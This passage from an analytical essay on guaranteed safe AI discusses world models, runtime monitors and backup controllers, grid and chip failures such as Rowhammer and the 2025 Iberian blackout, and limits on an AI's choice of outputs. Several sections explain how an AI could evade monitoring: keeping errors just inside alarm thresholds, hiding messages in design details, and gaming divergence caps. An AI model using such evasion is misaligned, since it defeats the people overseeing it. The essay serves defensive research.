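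Ando and Simon also offer supporters some help with the long run. They showed that a nearly separable system behaves like a set of independent blocks combined with a smaller system that has one variable per block. A model that must hold for a year may therefore need only one variable for the average demand of a million households. This requires each block to settle down internally much faster than the links between blocks take effect. The approach also suits some variables better than others. Nearly every business uses electricity, for example, so a grid's customers may not form a separate block.

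Later results limit what anyone can conclude from a small ε. *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) relates the accuracy of the approximation to both the strongest link between blocks and properties of the blocks themselves, including how strongly the parts of each block are linked. A link of 0.1 per cent between blocks is weak compared with internal links of 50 per cent but strong compared with internal links of 0.2 per cent. *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes* restates the central theorem, under which sufficiently weak links keep one measure of the difference between the linked and unlinked systems below any chosen error. The theorem doesn't show that the links between a particular grid and its customers are weak enough.

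The original theory is also about linear systems, in which a small push has a proportionally small effect. *A contraction based, singular perturbation approach to near-decomposability in complex systems* (2015) extends the idea to nonlinear systems using contraction analysis, which studies systems whose different trajectories converge over time. Parts of a grid behave this way, but protective relays don't. If a relay disconnects a line at 100 per cent of its rating and the line is at 99.95 per cent, an extra 0.1 per cent will disconnect it. Other lines then have to carry its power, and some may be close to their own limits.

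Weak links also don't always stay weak. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a safety record for autonomous vehicles might stop being valid if human drivers got used to the vehicles and drove more aggressively around them. They raise this as a weakness of testing, but a world model that assumed today's driving habits would have the same problem, because the AI's presence would have changed a variable that the model held fixed.

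### People as a list of possible actions

Supporters model unpredictable human behaviour as nondeterministic, and how well this works depends on which behaviours engineers include in the model.

In a toy grid, an AI controls a power station that supplies a town over two lines. The town uses 100 megawatts and each line can carry 120, so either line is enough on its own. An operator can open a breaker on each line, and the specification requires that the town never loses power. If the modelled operator may open any breaker at any time, they may open both, and the town then loses power whatever the AI does. No output can meet the specification, so the verifier rejects them all. The model is a sound overapproximation, but it is vacuous, meaning nothing useful follows from it.

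Engineers could instead assume that the operator never has both breakers open. Sensible outputs would then pass, but the guarantee would depend on an assumption about people. Suppose crews take one line out for maintenance 240 times a year, and in one job out of 10,000 the operator opens the other line by mistake. The town would then have about a 2.4 per cent chance each year of losing power this way. A better proof about the flow on the lines wouldn't reduce that risk.

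Sometimes engineers can replace an assumption about people with one about equipment. For example, they could install an interlock that prevents one breaker from opening while the other is open. The model could then let the operator try anything and still support a useful proof. Interlocks work when a person can cause harm only by operating a particular device. No comparable device can make an operator believe an alarm or call a repair crew in time.

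The specification could instead compare the AI with ordinary dispatch, requiring that, for every sequence of breaker operations, the town loses power under the AI only if it would also have lost power under ordinary dispatch. An operator who opened both breakers would no longer make the AI fail the specification, so the proof would not be vacuous. However, this compares the two systems under the same sequence of operations, and the sequences may differ if the operator reacts to the AI's outputs. The verifier would then have to compare the AI with the worst possible operator against ordinary dispatch with a careful operator, and the AI would fail again.

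Hatfield-Dodds's doubt that useful sound overapproximations are feasible is strongest here. Ammann answers critics who think a guarantee needs perfect prediction by pointing out that a model can be accurate without being exact. This doesn't fully answer Hatfield-Dodds, because a model can always be made more accurate by making its predictions less specific. Engineers need predictions that are both true and narrow enough to be useful. Physics provides many of these for temperatures and line flows, but the statements we can be sure of about an individual person are usually too broad to prove much.

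A commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. In reply, someone suggested assuming that people are safe from any message shorter than some number of bits, but accepted that nobody yet knows what the number should be. The suggestion is similar to Ammann's proposal to restrict an AI's answer to a single bit. Until the number is known, this too is an assumption about people, though an unusually precise one.

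### What a monitor and a backup controller can catch

Engineers were running untrusted controllers safely long before guaranteed safe AI. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes the Simplex architecture, which was then about 20 years old. The architecture uses two controllers for one physical process. The advanced controller performs well but may contain errors. The baseline controller is simpler, and engineers certify it in advance along with a decision module that switches between the two. The process therefore stays under proper control even if the advanced controller has bugs.

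The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, follows this pattern. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), which gives this example, also describes a disagreement among engineers: some put most of the verification effort into the backup, the monitor and the switching logic, while others do not need to assume that the backup is safe.

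Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, belong to the second group. They replaced advance verification of the baseline controller with checks during operation, and proved that the architecture is safe. In one of their case studies, neural networks kept groups of simulated F-16s from colliding, even though the controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands.

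Ammann uses this design to answer the complaint that proofs about AI will cover only short periods. The verifier only has to show that the next few steps will leave the system in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the baseline controller can still reach safety. It doesn't have to show that the advanced controller will be safe forever. If a command would take the system out of the recoverable states, the baseline controller takes over before that happens.

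For example, suppose a power line has a hard limit of 100 megawatts, the baseline controller needs four minutes to stop a rise in the flow, and demand in the world model can raise the flow by at most 2 megawatts a minute. Any flow up to 92 megawatts is recoverable, because 92 + 4 × 2 = 100. The monitor therefore blocks any command that would take the flow above 92, whether it comes from a bug, a poor estimate or an AI that is trying to overload the line. Engineers no longer have to trust the AI's controller to protect the line.

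But the figure of 92 comes from the world model. If an omitted variable makes demand rise by 3 megawatts a minute, a takeover at 92 leads to a flow of 104, even though every component works as designed. The backup protects against errors in the advanced controller, but not against errors in the model that engineers used to decide when the backup should act.

A runtime monitor of the kind Dalrymple and colleagues recommend could help here, because it compares observations with the model's predictions. If it detected a rise of 3 megawatts a minute while the flow was still at 70, engineers could lower the threshold to 88 in time, but the same observation at 92 would come too late. Monitoring works best when the model's error first appears under harmless conditions.

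Noise in the measurements makes small errors hard to detect. Suppose the gaps between a line's predicted and measured flow are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of about 5 megawatts. With five-minute readings, a monitor that raises an alarm at three standard deviations would give about 280 false alarms a year on one line. An alarm at five standard deviations would give one about every 17 years, but it would usually miss a one-off error smaller than 25 megawatts. Averaging can reveal a steady error of 1 megawatt, but only after about 225 readings, or 19 hours. An AI that knew the threshold could also choose outputs that kept the gap just inside it.

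Some omitted variables don't affect any measurement until the harm occurs. For example, a hospital might stop testing its emergency generator because the AI has made the grid so reliable. Voltages, flows and frequency would still match the model, and no grid sensor would show that the next power cut had become more dangerous. Better sensors help only if engineers already suspect which variable to measure.

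A backup also needs a safe state to put the system in. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, and the same is true of a grid. A runtime monitor on a finished chip can at most slow the chip down or shut it off, since it can't restore an earlier layout.

Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but says it would be "entirely pointless" if its supporters really believed they had a guarantee. Monitoring is compatible with a guarantee, because the proof holds only if the model is accurate, and the monitor tests whether it still is. He is right, though, that the combination is weaker than "guarantee" suggests. Safety then depends on the monitor detecting errors in time, so engineers need evidence about how often it does.

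### What every safety method has to assume

Dickson's critique applies to proofs about physical systems in general. He argues that any guarantee will be about a simplified and uncertain representation of the world, not the world itself. His example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software would run as designed, but they had no proof about the landing, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the software from working.

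Ammann accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that they need not be either completely certain or mere estimates, because a verifier can prove an upper limit on a probability. Dickson says that claims for formal models would be much more reasonable if supporters promised only rough estimates of failure rates. These positions are closer than they first appear, because in the bound p + d, the verifier proves p, but anyone who wants a value for d has to estimate it.

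Dalrymple and colleagues reply more broadly that every strategy for making AI safe relies on assumptions about the real world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so that others can check them. This is a good reason to prefer an explicit model to a vague one. But it doesn't help show that residual influence is negligible, because a method can have clearer assumptions than its rivals and still leave a large risk.

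They also argue that dangerous AI would be evidence that accurate models are possible. In many scenarios where people lose control of an AI, it reliably carries out complicated plans, which it could do only if the world were predictable enough. But an attacker and a defender need different kinds of knowledge. An AI that wanted to cause a blackout would need to understand one path that works, while a world model that ruled out blackouts would have to cover every path, in a form people could audit.

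Omohundro argues that a complex system without a formal proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, because powerful AI systems will find and exploit any weaknesses it has. If he is right, proofs are necessary for safety. The claim that they are also nearly sufficient in narrow domains needs separate support.

Hatfield-Dodds similarly complains that advocates of guaranteed safe AI restrict the approach to well-understood closed domains when they discuss feasibility, but appeal to the dangers of current and near-future AI in general when they explain why it matters. Ammann argues that narrow applications could still reduce the wider danger, for example by making power grids and water supplies harder to attack. That depends on the applications working, and Hatfield-Dodds says he would rather see a demonstration project, and perhaps lose his bet on the matter, than read more detailed papers.

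## Physical effects that engineering models leave out

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI have their strongest case in physics, because engineers have spent decades testing their models of transistors, wires and generators. Even so, chips and power grids have surprised the people who model them, sometimes badly.

### How margins hide the physics of a chip

The exact speed of a transistor depends on its temperature, its supply voltage, small manufacturing variations and the electrical activity of its neighbours. Chip designers can ignore most of this because they treat any voltage in a low range as 0 and any voltage in a high range as 1, and the gap between the ranges absorbs noise. They also use a clock so that the circuit reads each signal only after it has had time to settle.

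Suppose a chip's clock ticks every 1,000 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Timing software assumes slow transistors, a low supply voltage and an unfavourable temperature, and calculates that the slowest signal needs 900 picoseconds. If the designers require 50 picoseconds of slack, the signal passes with another 50 to spare. If the software left out a neighbouring wire that delays the signal by 20 picoseconds, the signal still arrives on time and the chip computes the function that engineers proved it would. Design rules build similar margins into widths and spacings.

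A margin can therefore absorb an effect that nobody has identified, but only if the effect is small and acts on the quantity that has the margin. Timing slack, for example, does not help if activity in one part of a chip changes a stored bit in another.

### Rowhammer

Computer memory has this problem. A computer's main memory (DRAM) stores each bit as a small electric charge and arranges the bits in rows. To read a bit, the chip activates its whole row. *PuDHammer* (2025) defines Rowhammer as the effect in which repeatedly activating one row, the aggressor, flips bits in physically nearby rows, the victims. Each row has a minimum number of activations below which no bits flip. A single activation is harmless, but the disturbance adds up, much as the effect of a weak link between two parts of a system does over many steps.

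In a 2014 paper, *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that reading data in DRAM can flip bits in neighbouring data. They had been looking for this effect. According to their later account, *Retrospective* (2023), they knew that reading data disturbs neighbouring data in flash memory, wondered how common this was in DRAM, and began testing chips in the summer of 2012. *RowHammer* (2016) reports that 110 of 129 memory modules made between 2008 and 2014 were vulnerable, and that the oldest vulnerable module dated from 2010. A short program with no special privileges could flip the bits.

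The usual sign-off checks would not have caught this. The logic was correct, so it would have passed equivalence checking, and timing analysis does not account for how often a row has been activated. The design rules reflected what the manufacturer could build reliably, and the modules were reliable in ordinary use. Only a test that activated the same row many thousands of times would have revealed the fault, and engineers would have needed a reason to run it.

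Rowhammer also undermines proofs about software, including those for the seL4 microkernel, because they assume that the hardware works as specified, so that reading one address leaves the others unchanged. In 2015 researchers at Google's Project Zero used Rowhammer to let an ordinary program take control of a computer. Even a valid proof that the program could never do this would have been wrong about the real computer, because it would have relied on that assumption.

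### Circuits that evolved outside the model

In 1996, Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary algorithm, unrestricted by design rules, to configure 100 cells of a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic the user can rewire. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone without a clock. The algorithm loaded each candidate onto the real chip, scored how well its output separated the tones, and bred new candidates from the best ones. After several thousand generations, the algorithm produced a working circuit.

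Thompson then tried to find out how by holding individual cells at a constant value. Some cells affected the result even though they had no wired path to the output. They probably acted through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling, neither of which appears in a logic diagram. The circuit also worked less well when he loaded it onto a different part of the same chip.

In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported using a similar algorithm to connect transistors on a circuit board, hoping to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates its own regular signal. Some of the circuits that scored well generated no signal of their own. They amplified radio waves from nearby computers, which they picked up using the tracks on the board as an aerial.

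Standard checks would have rejected both designs. Thompson's circuit had no clock for timing software to test it against, and a logic simulation would not have reproduced its behaviour. A simulator that did not model radio waves would have shown Bird and Layzell's circuits to be useless as oscillators. This is good evidence for the view that the unmodelled influence is negligible, because sign-off blocks designs that need unmodelled physics to work.

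However, the checks would have caught these circuits only because engineers test whether a design works in the model. A design that works in the model but has an unmodelled side effect would pass, as the memory modules did. A verifier that checked only a safety rule, such as a limit on power consumption, might also have accepted Thompson's circuit.

### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

In each of the three grid failures below, equipment behaved in ways the grid's operators had not expected. AI did not cause any of the failures.

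At 4:52 pm on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. Protective equipment cleared the fault in under a tenth of a second, and the line was working normally about 20 seconds later. *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019), by National Grid ESO, the company that operated Britain's grid, gives the losses that followed.

| What stopped generating | Loss (MW) | Running total (MW) |
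|---|---|---|
| Small generators whose protection reacted to the lightning | 150 | 150 |
| Hornsea offshore wind farm | 737 | 887 |
| Steam turbine at Little Barford, a gas power station | 244 | 1,131 |
| Small generators whose protection reacted to the falling frequency | 350 | 1,481 |
| First gas turbine at Little Barford | 210 | 1,691 |
| Second gas turbine at Little Barford | 187 | 1,878 |

The operator held backup for a loss of 1,000 megawatts, as the rules required. Frequency fell to 49.1 hertz and had begun to recover when the first gas turbine tripped. At 48.8 hertz, automatic relays cut off about 5 per cent of demand, and 1.1 million customers lost power for 15 to 45 minutes.

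The grid operator had expected to lose some small generators after a lightning strike, but not the two large power stations. Ørsted, which runs the Hornsea wind farm, said that the farm's control system had reacted to a poorly damped electrical resonance (quoted in Watt-Logic, 2019). Current± reported that the same instability had appeared about ten minutes earlier without reducing output, and that Ørsted's own modelling had already shown problems with voltage control at full capacity. Ørsted's model therefore included at least part of the problem, but the people balancing the grid were relying on a different model.

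The losses also show the danger of multiplying failure probabilities when the failures may not be independent. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that if two components each fail with a probability of at most 1/n, and the failures are independent, both fail with a probability of at most 1/n². If n is 1,000, that is at most one in a million. Hornsea and Little Barford failed immediately after the same lightning strike, so an estimate that treated their failures as independent would have been far too low.

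Some of the worst disruption happened outside the electricity system. About 60 trains shut down when the grid frequency fell below 49 hertz, and half of them needed a technician to come and restart them. A proof that the grid would stay above 48.8 hertz would not have ruled out these shutdowns unless the specification also covered the trains' software.

### Virginia, 10 July 2024

NERC's *Incident Review*, published in January 2025 by the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids, describes a sudden loss of demand, whereas grid engineers ordinarily worry about losing generation. A lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. The line's controls were set to try reconnecting three times from each end, and each attempt met the same fault, so the area had six brief voltage dips within 82 seconds. Protective equipment cleared the fault correctly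 each time.

The operators had not anticipated the loss of about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand during those 82 seconds. No utility equipment had disconnected it. Many data centres use a control that counts voltage dips and typically switches the site to backup power after three dips in a minute. About 1,260 megawatts dropped at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off for hours because staff had to reconnect the sites by hand.

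The reconnection settings for lines and the counting rule for data centres were each sensible alone, but combining them caused trouble. An AI that chose when to reconnect lines would have affected demand through a counter that its world model probably lacked, even though it used only a listed actuator. The grid came through this event easily, with frequency peaking at 60.047 hertz, so the event is evidence of a large omitted effect but not of serious harm.

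### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The collapse of the Spanish and Portuguese grids caused serious harm. More than 50 million people lost power, some for as long as 16 hours. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the first grid collapse driven by rising voltage.

Voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth in a grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby. Most renewable plants in Spain absorbed it in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. A plant that absorbed 20 units while producing 100 megawatts would absorb only 10 units at 50 megawatts. A fall in output therefore raised the voltage, and if it rose far enough, protective relays disconnected more plants, which stopped absorbing reactive power.

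Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises the final report of the expert panel that investigated the blackout. Half an hour before the collapse, operators damped two oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, and both measures raised the voltage. From 12:32, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Another 208 megawatts of small wind and solar units reduced output or disconnected for reasons the panel could not establish.

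According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the main losses came in three steps:

- 355 megawatts near Granada at 12:32:57;
- 727 megawatts near Badajoz at 12:33:16;
- 928 megawatts across five provinces at 12:33:17.

The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected by 12:33:21. Eight seconds later the whole Iberian Peninsula was without power, according to Digital Substation, which also reports that the grid had passed every N−1 calculation that morning.

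Spanish rules allowed voltage on the main network to reach 435 kilovolts, but generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age, which left almost no margin between a permitted voltage and one that caused disconnections. Some relays were set lower than the rules allowed, and at least ten disconnections broke the requirements. Operators still had unused reactors, which absorb reactive power, but had to switch them on by hand.

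How engineers define a violation also matters. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a reposted extract from the panel's final report, notes that voltage in Spain stayed more than 10 per cent above nominal for 16 seconds. The official incident scale counts an overvoltage only after 30 seconds, so a safety specification with the same threshold would not have classed the voltage that brought the grid down as a violation.

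### What the grid models lacked

The physics in all three cases was standard. Engineers have long known that voltage rises when equipment stops absorbing reactive power. But the operators lacked accurate information about relay settings, control software and rooftop solar panels that belonged to other companies and to households. Networks' *What can we learn from August 9th?* reports that even the figures for small generators lost in 2019 are estimates, because the local network companies lacked detailed monitoring.

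Rowhammer was a different kind of omission because the memory's specification did not cover the effect at all. More accurate data about the modules would not have helped anyone who was not already considering repeated activation of a memory row.

Supporters can reasonably say that a world model built for guaranteed safe AI would do better than the models these operators used. It could assume, for example, that any Spanish generator might disconnect whenever the voltage went above 420 kilovolts, the upper limit the panel recommends. The verifier would then accept only plans that kept the voltage below 420 after any single failure. Engineers would not need to know each relay's settings, but they would have to pay for more equipment to control voltage. In Britain, covering everything that failed in 2019 would have required almost twice as much backup.

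This would be an improvement, but like any nondeterministic model, it protects only against behaviour that someone thought to include. Before July 2024, few engineers would have insisted on a model in which a counter could cause 1,500 megawatts of demand to disappear.

The British event also gives a rough estimate of ε, the chance of a model error at each step. National Grid ESO said that its emergency relays had not cut off customers in over a decade. A decade contains about 1.05 million five-minute steps, so one such event corresponds to a rate of roughly one in a million per step. That is about 100 times the rate that would keep the yearly risk below 0.1 per cent. With only one event to go on, the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. The figure also comes from a grid that people ran in familiar ways.

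### Meeting an effect by chance and finding it by search

Ordinary use triggers an omitted effect only by accident. Most programs never activate one row of memory often enough to flip a bit, partly because processors keep frequently used data in a separate, faster memory. Vulnerable modules could therefore work for years without obvious trouble. Once attackers knew about Rowhammer, they wrote programs that caused it every time they ran. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that an adversary may be better than testers at finding dangerous inputs.

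Thompson's algorithm shows that a search can use an effect without understanding it or intending to use it. The algorithm kept whatever scored well, and some of what scored well depended on physics outside the logic diagram. This was possible because Thompson measured the scores on the real chip.

If an AI searches only inside a world model, an effect that the model leaves out can't raise an output's score, so the search doesn't directly favour outputs that use it. This is a strong argument that the unmodeled influence is negligible. The argument stops applying if the AI also learns from results on the real grid, because those results include the omitted effects. It also fails if the AI already knows about the effect, for example from research papers on Rowhammer in its training data, and has some reason of its own to use it.

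Spanish voltage limits show how a search inside the model can still drift towards a harm the model omits. For the same power, the energy a line wastes as heat falls with the square of the voltage, so running at 435 kilovolts instead of 420 reduces that waste by about 7 per cent. An optimiser told to minimise losses would have had a reason to keep voltages close to 435, where generators were entitled to disconnect. Operators reached that region on some days, and an optimiser might have kept voltages there.

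Chip layouts have a similar problem with timing slack. A program that saves power will slow down every signal that has time to spare, until many of them only just meet the limit. Suppose, for illustration, that each signal close to the limit has a one in a million chance of meeting an unmodelled delay larger than the margin. A chip with 10 such signals has a risk of about 1 in 100,000, while one with 10,000 has a risk of up to 1 per cent, though both chips pass the same check. This effect doesn't depend on an AI with bad intentions, and it adds to the amplification that occurs when an AI picks the best of many candidates.

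### What each repair fixes

Engineers often learn from cases like these. Ørsted updated the Hornsea software within a month of the outage, according to Utility Week. The *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) from Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, called for better modelling of complex generators and a review of how sensitive small generators' protection should be. Memory manufacturers changed their chips, and processor designers changed the controllers that manage them. Each repair makes the same failure less likely to recur, so the record of past failures overstates the risk from those particular effects.

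Similar effects have also appeared in new forms. *RowPress* (2023) studies a related fault, in which keeping a row active for a long time, rather than activating it repeatedly, flips nearby bits. It notes that Rowhammer gets worse as manufacturers make memory cells smaller. *PuDHammer* tests for such disturbances when a chip uses its memory to compute as well as to store data. As the industry makes memory denser and finds new uses for it, the old measurements no longer cover the new designs and uses. *RowHammer* (2019) warns that several types of memory may have other undiscovered faults of this kind.

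Something similar happened on the grids. The expert panel found that the Iberian blackout had causes closely resembling those of a 2024 incident in south-east Europe. A separate investigation concluded that overvoltage had also caused a blackout in North Macedonia, Balkan Green Energy News reported. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), funded by two Spanish power companies, adds that overvoltage had frequently disconnected Spanish generators before April 2025. Those disconnections were warnings that the models were wrong or the margins too small, but nobody fixed the problem in time.

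Virginia is the clearest test of whether publishing an explanation is enough. Data centres there dropped off the grid again in February 2025, six weeks after NERC's review appeared. According to PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and neighbouring areas, a much larger disconnection followed on 22 July 2026. A fault on another 230-kilovolt line led data centres to disconnect 2,970 megawatts. The lost demand raised the voltage, which caused more data centres to disconnect, bringing the total to about 3,800 megawatts. The grid had no serious problems, and operators restored the balance within nine minutes.

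Ørsted could repair Hornsea quickly because it controlled the software, but PJM does not control the data centres, and NERC's reliability standards do not yet apply to them. Federal regulators have ordered NERC to submit a first set of rules by the end of 2026, but PJM does not expect data centres to be required to stay connected through brief disturbances until 2027. Until they comply, an accurate world model of PJM's grid has to allow for the sudden loss of at least 3,800 megawatts of demand, two and a half times the loss that surprised its operators in 2024.

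## How much choice the proof leaves to the AI

Engineers can add relay settings or a data centre's dip counter to a model once they know these matter, but they can't add an effect that nobody has thought of. Some supporters of guaranteed safe AI therefore propose limiting how much the AI gets to choose, which would limit its influence through every channel at once. If only one output can pass the verifier, the AI can't exploit an omitted variable by choosing among valid outputs.

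*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes limiting the AI's choice of solution as a defense against steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. Critics worry that a very capable AI could hide dangerous effects in a solution that passes every check. Ammann replies that the verifier should require proof that a solution is unique as well as correct. The AI could then either give the one correct answer or decline to answer, which limits it to one bit of influence. If uniqueness is too hard to prove, she would accept a cap on the entropy of the AI's choice among valid solutions.

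### Counting choice in bits

A bit is the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely options. Four equally likely options take 2 bits, eight take 3, and N take log₂ N. Entropy extends this to options with unequal probabilities. If option i has probability pᵢ, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. If an AI picks each of four valid dispatches a quarter of the time, its choice has an entropy of 2 bits. If it picks one of them 97 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent, the entropy is about 0.24 bits.

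The number of bits in an AI's output limits how many courses of events it can choose between, and this limit doesn't depend on the world model. An AI with hidden goals can pursue them only through its choice of output. If it has two possible outputs, it can bring about at most two courses of events, even if those outputs affect the world through channels that engineers haven't listed.

An entropy cap should limit the number of valid options that the specification leaves open. A million options is about 20 bits, whichever one the AI prefers. Capping the entropy of the AI's actual choices would be unsafe, because an AI that always picked the same harmful layout out of a million valid ones would have an entropy of zero.

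### A dispatch with one answer

Grid dispatch can come close to Ammann's ideal. Suppose two power stations must supply 300 megawatts between them for an hour. Station A can produce x megawatts for £(20x + 0.05x²), and station B can produce y megawatts for £(30y + 0.05y²). These costs are strictly convex, meaning here that each extra megawatt costs more than the one before. The cheapest split is 200 megawatts from A and 100 from B, at £9,500. Shifting 10 megawatts from either station to the other raises the cost to £9,510.

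No other split can be as cheap. If two different splits tied for cheapest, their average would also supply 300 megawatts but cost less than either, because the cost curves bend upwards. The argument also works for hundreds of generators if the constraints are linear, because the average of two dispatches that satisfy linear constraints satisfies them too. The simplified network equations that dispatch software usually uses are linear.

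The proof is easy to check. When the stations produce 200 and 100 megawatts, the next megawatt would cost £40 from either one. Because costs are convex and neither station is at its limit, this equality means no other split is cheaper.

The set-points can still leave the AI some choice. If the verifier ignores differences smaller than a megawatt and the AI writes its set-points to three decimal places, the AI can choose those decimals freely. For 100 generators, that is nearly 1,000 bits in every dispatch. A small trusted program should therefore round the set-points before anyone else sees them.

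Uniqueness is easiest to prove where a powerful AI adds least, since ordinary software already solves convex dispatch problems. Practical problems can also have several optimal solutions. Many wholesale markets let generators offer a block of power at a fixed price, so the cost is not strictly convex. If two stations both offer power at £40 and must supply 100 megawatts between them, every split costs the same.

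Operators usually decide a day ahead which power stations to start. The averaging argument fails for these on/off decisions because a station can't be half started. If an operator needs 10 out of 20 identical stations, there are 184,756 equally cheap choices, or about 17.5 bits.

Real stations differ slightly, so one schedule will usually be the cheapest, but the software rarely proves which. It normally stops when it finds a schedule within a small margin of the lowest possible cost. If the margin is 0.1 per cent and a day's power costs £10 million, any schedule within £10,000 of the minimum is good enough. If a million schedules qualify, the choice among them can carry about 20 bits of information.

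This is probably the best use of a uniqueness proof with a powerful AI. The AI would find the cheapest schedule and prove that no other is cheaper, and checking the proof would be easier than producing it, as with a barrier certificate. In the example, the AI would save up to £10,000 a day and lose almost all its freedom to choose. But the proof might be very long, and the AI would have to decline whenever it couldn't finish in time.

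### Hundreds of free bits in a layout

A chip layout leaves the AI far more choice. Placing 100 different blocks on 1,000 sites allows 1,000 × 999 × … × 901 arrangements, or about 990 bits of choice. Even if only one arrangement in 2²⁰⁰ meets the specification, about 790 bits remain, which is enough to encode a message of nearly 100 characters.

Requiring better layouts barely reduces the AI's choice. If the verifier accepted only the best billionth of the valid arrangements, it would remove another 30 bits of choice and leave 760. Leaving only one answer would require a proof that one placement beats all the others, and nobody knows how to produce that proof for a chip of realistic size. AlphaChip's reward measures how good a layout is, but it doesn't prove that no better layout exists.

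| Decision | Valid options | Bits of choice |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatch with strictly convex costs, after rounding | 1 | 0, plus up to 1 for declining |
| Sharing 100 MW between two equally priced stations, in whole megawatts | 101 | 6.7 |
| Starting 10 of 20 identical stations | 184,756 | 17.5 |
| Placing 100 blocks on 1,000 sites, if one placement in 2²⁰⁰ is valid | About 2⁷⁹⁰ | 790 |

Some of this choice is harmless because swapping interchangeable blocks doesn't change how the layout behaves. If 20 of the blocks are interchangeable, the swaps account for 61 bits, which a trusted program can remove by always putting those blocks in the same order. The remaining bits correspond to layouts with different wire lengths, temperatures and electrical interference, so relabelling can't remove them.

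Software has the same problem. Programmers can write a function in many ways that compute the same result but differ in timing or memory use, and a proof of correctness normally allows any of them. Ammann's programme at ARIA aims to have fleets of AI agents produce formally verified artefacts at unprecedented speed and scale.

### Fixed rules and random choice

When several outputs are equally good, a fixed tie-breaking rule can pick one. For example, two power stations that offer the same price could split the demand evenly. Humans would write the rule in advance, so the AI would have no say in which one is picked.

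The AI would then have to prove that its output is the one the rule selects. For an even split, the proof takes one line. For a rule such as "choose the first valid placement in alphabetical order", it means proving that no earlier placement is valid, which may be as hard as finding the best one. Using the same rule every day also repeats any mistake in it. If the rule always starts the first station on a list, that station wears out sooner, and a harm the model omits could build up in the same place.

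Random selection avoids such repetition only if the system draws from the full set of valid layouts, most of which will be much worse than the best. If the AI submits 1,000 valid layouts and a trusted random number generator picks one, the AI still chose the 1,000, and all of them might contain the same hidden flaw.

Dalrymple has suggested a compromise using GFlowNets, neural networks that learn to sample solutions in proportion to a score instead of always returning the highest-scoring one. He would then try to bound how far the AI's choices differ from the average of all correct behaviour, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, although he said he had not worked out all the details. This divergence averages, over the AI's outputs, how many bits more likely each one is than under impartial sampling.

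A cap on the AI's average divergence from impartial sampling is weak protection against rare harmful outputs. Suppose impartial sampling would produce a harmful output one time in 10,000. If no output could be more than twice as likely as under impartial sampling, the risk would be at most one in 5,000. But if the AI only has to keep its divergence below one bit on average, it can choose a harmful output 11 per cent of the time and sample almost impartially otherwise. Harmful outputs are then over 1,000 times as likely as under impartial sampling, but the average stays below one bit because the AI chooses them only 11 per cent of the time. Even if the impartial risk were one in a billion, the same cap would allow a risk of about 4 per cent. A useful cap therefore has to apply to every output, which is harder to prove.

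Random selection would also make it harder for operators to reproduce a decision after an accident, unless someone recorded the random numbers.

### Messages hidden in a design

In a discussion on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, under the post announcing his and his colleagues' paper, Dalrymple himself wrote that a malicious AI could encode harmful messages in irrelevant details of an engineering design and then prove that the design met its specification. He expected enough training with a GFlowNet objective to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, because it would penalise complicated designs and also penalise an AI that kept favouring some designs over others of equal complexity.

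A complexity penalty works because hiding a message in a layout makes the layout's description longer. A layout that follows a simple pattern has a short description, and hiding 100 characters in it would add several hundred bits. Short messages are harder to catch, because if good layouts ordinarily differ in complexity by 50 bits, a 20-bit message would not stand out.

Joe Collman, Dalrymple's critic in the exchange, wrote in *All of Joe Collman's Comments + Replies* that an AI could manipulate people by strategically leaving information out. This is a serious problem for the complexity penalty, because omitting a warning makes a report shorter. Collman doubted that reducing any single simple quantity would make an AI safe, unless designers reduced it so far that the AI became useless. He also pointed out that a complexity penalty would remove unanticipated helpful ideas along with the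 harmful ones.

The two-station dispatch is a partial counterexample to Collman's view about usefulness. It leaves the AI almost no choice and still produces the cheapest power. But ordinary software can find that dispatch, so Collman may be right about the problems people would want a powerful AI to solve. Dalrymple seems to share some of this concern, because he thought the most likely failure of his approach was an AI that does nothing.

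Dalrymple wanted to fund an experiment on hidden messages by the end of 2025. He compared it to "sleeper agents" research, in which researchers train a model to conceal bad behaviour and then test whether safety training removes it. For chip layouts, researchers might train a model to hide messages, apply the penalty, and see whether anyone could still decode them. Collman thought the experiment was probably a good idea, but said its result would deserve a label closer to "We haven't yet found a way in which this is unsafe" than to "Guaranteed safe". A successful test would show that the penalty removes the kinds of message researchers had planted, but an AI might invent other kinds.

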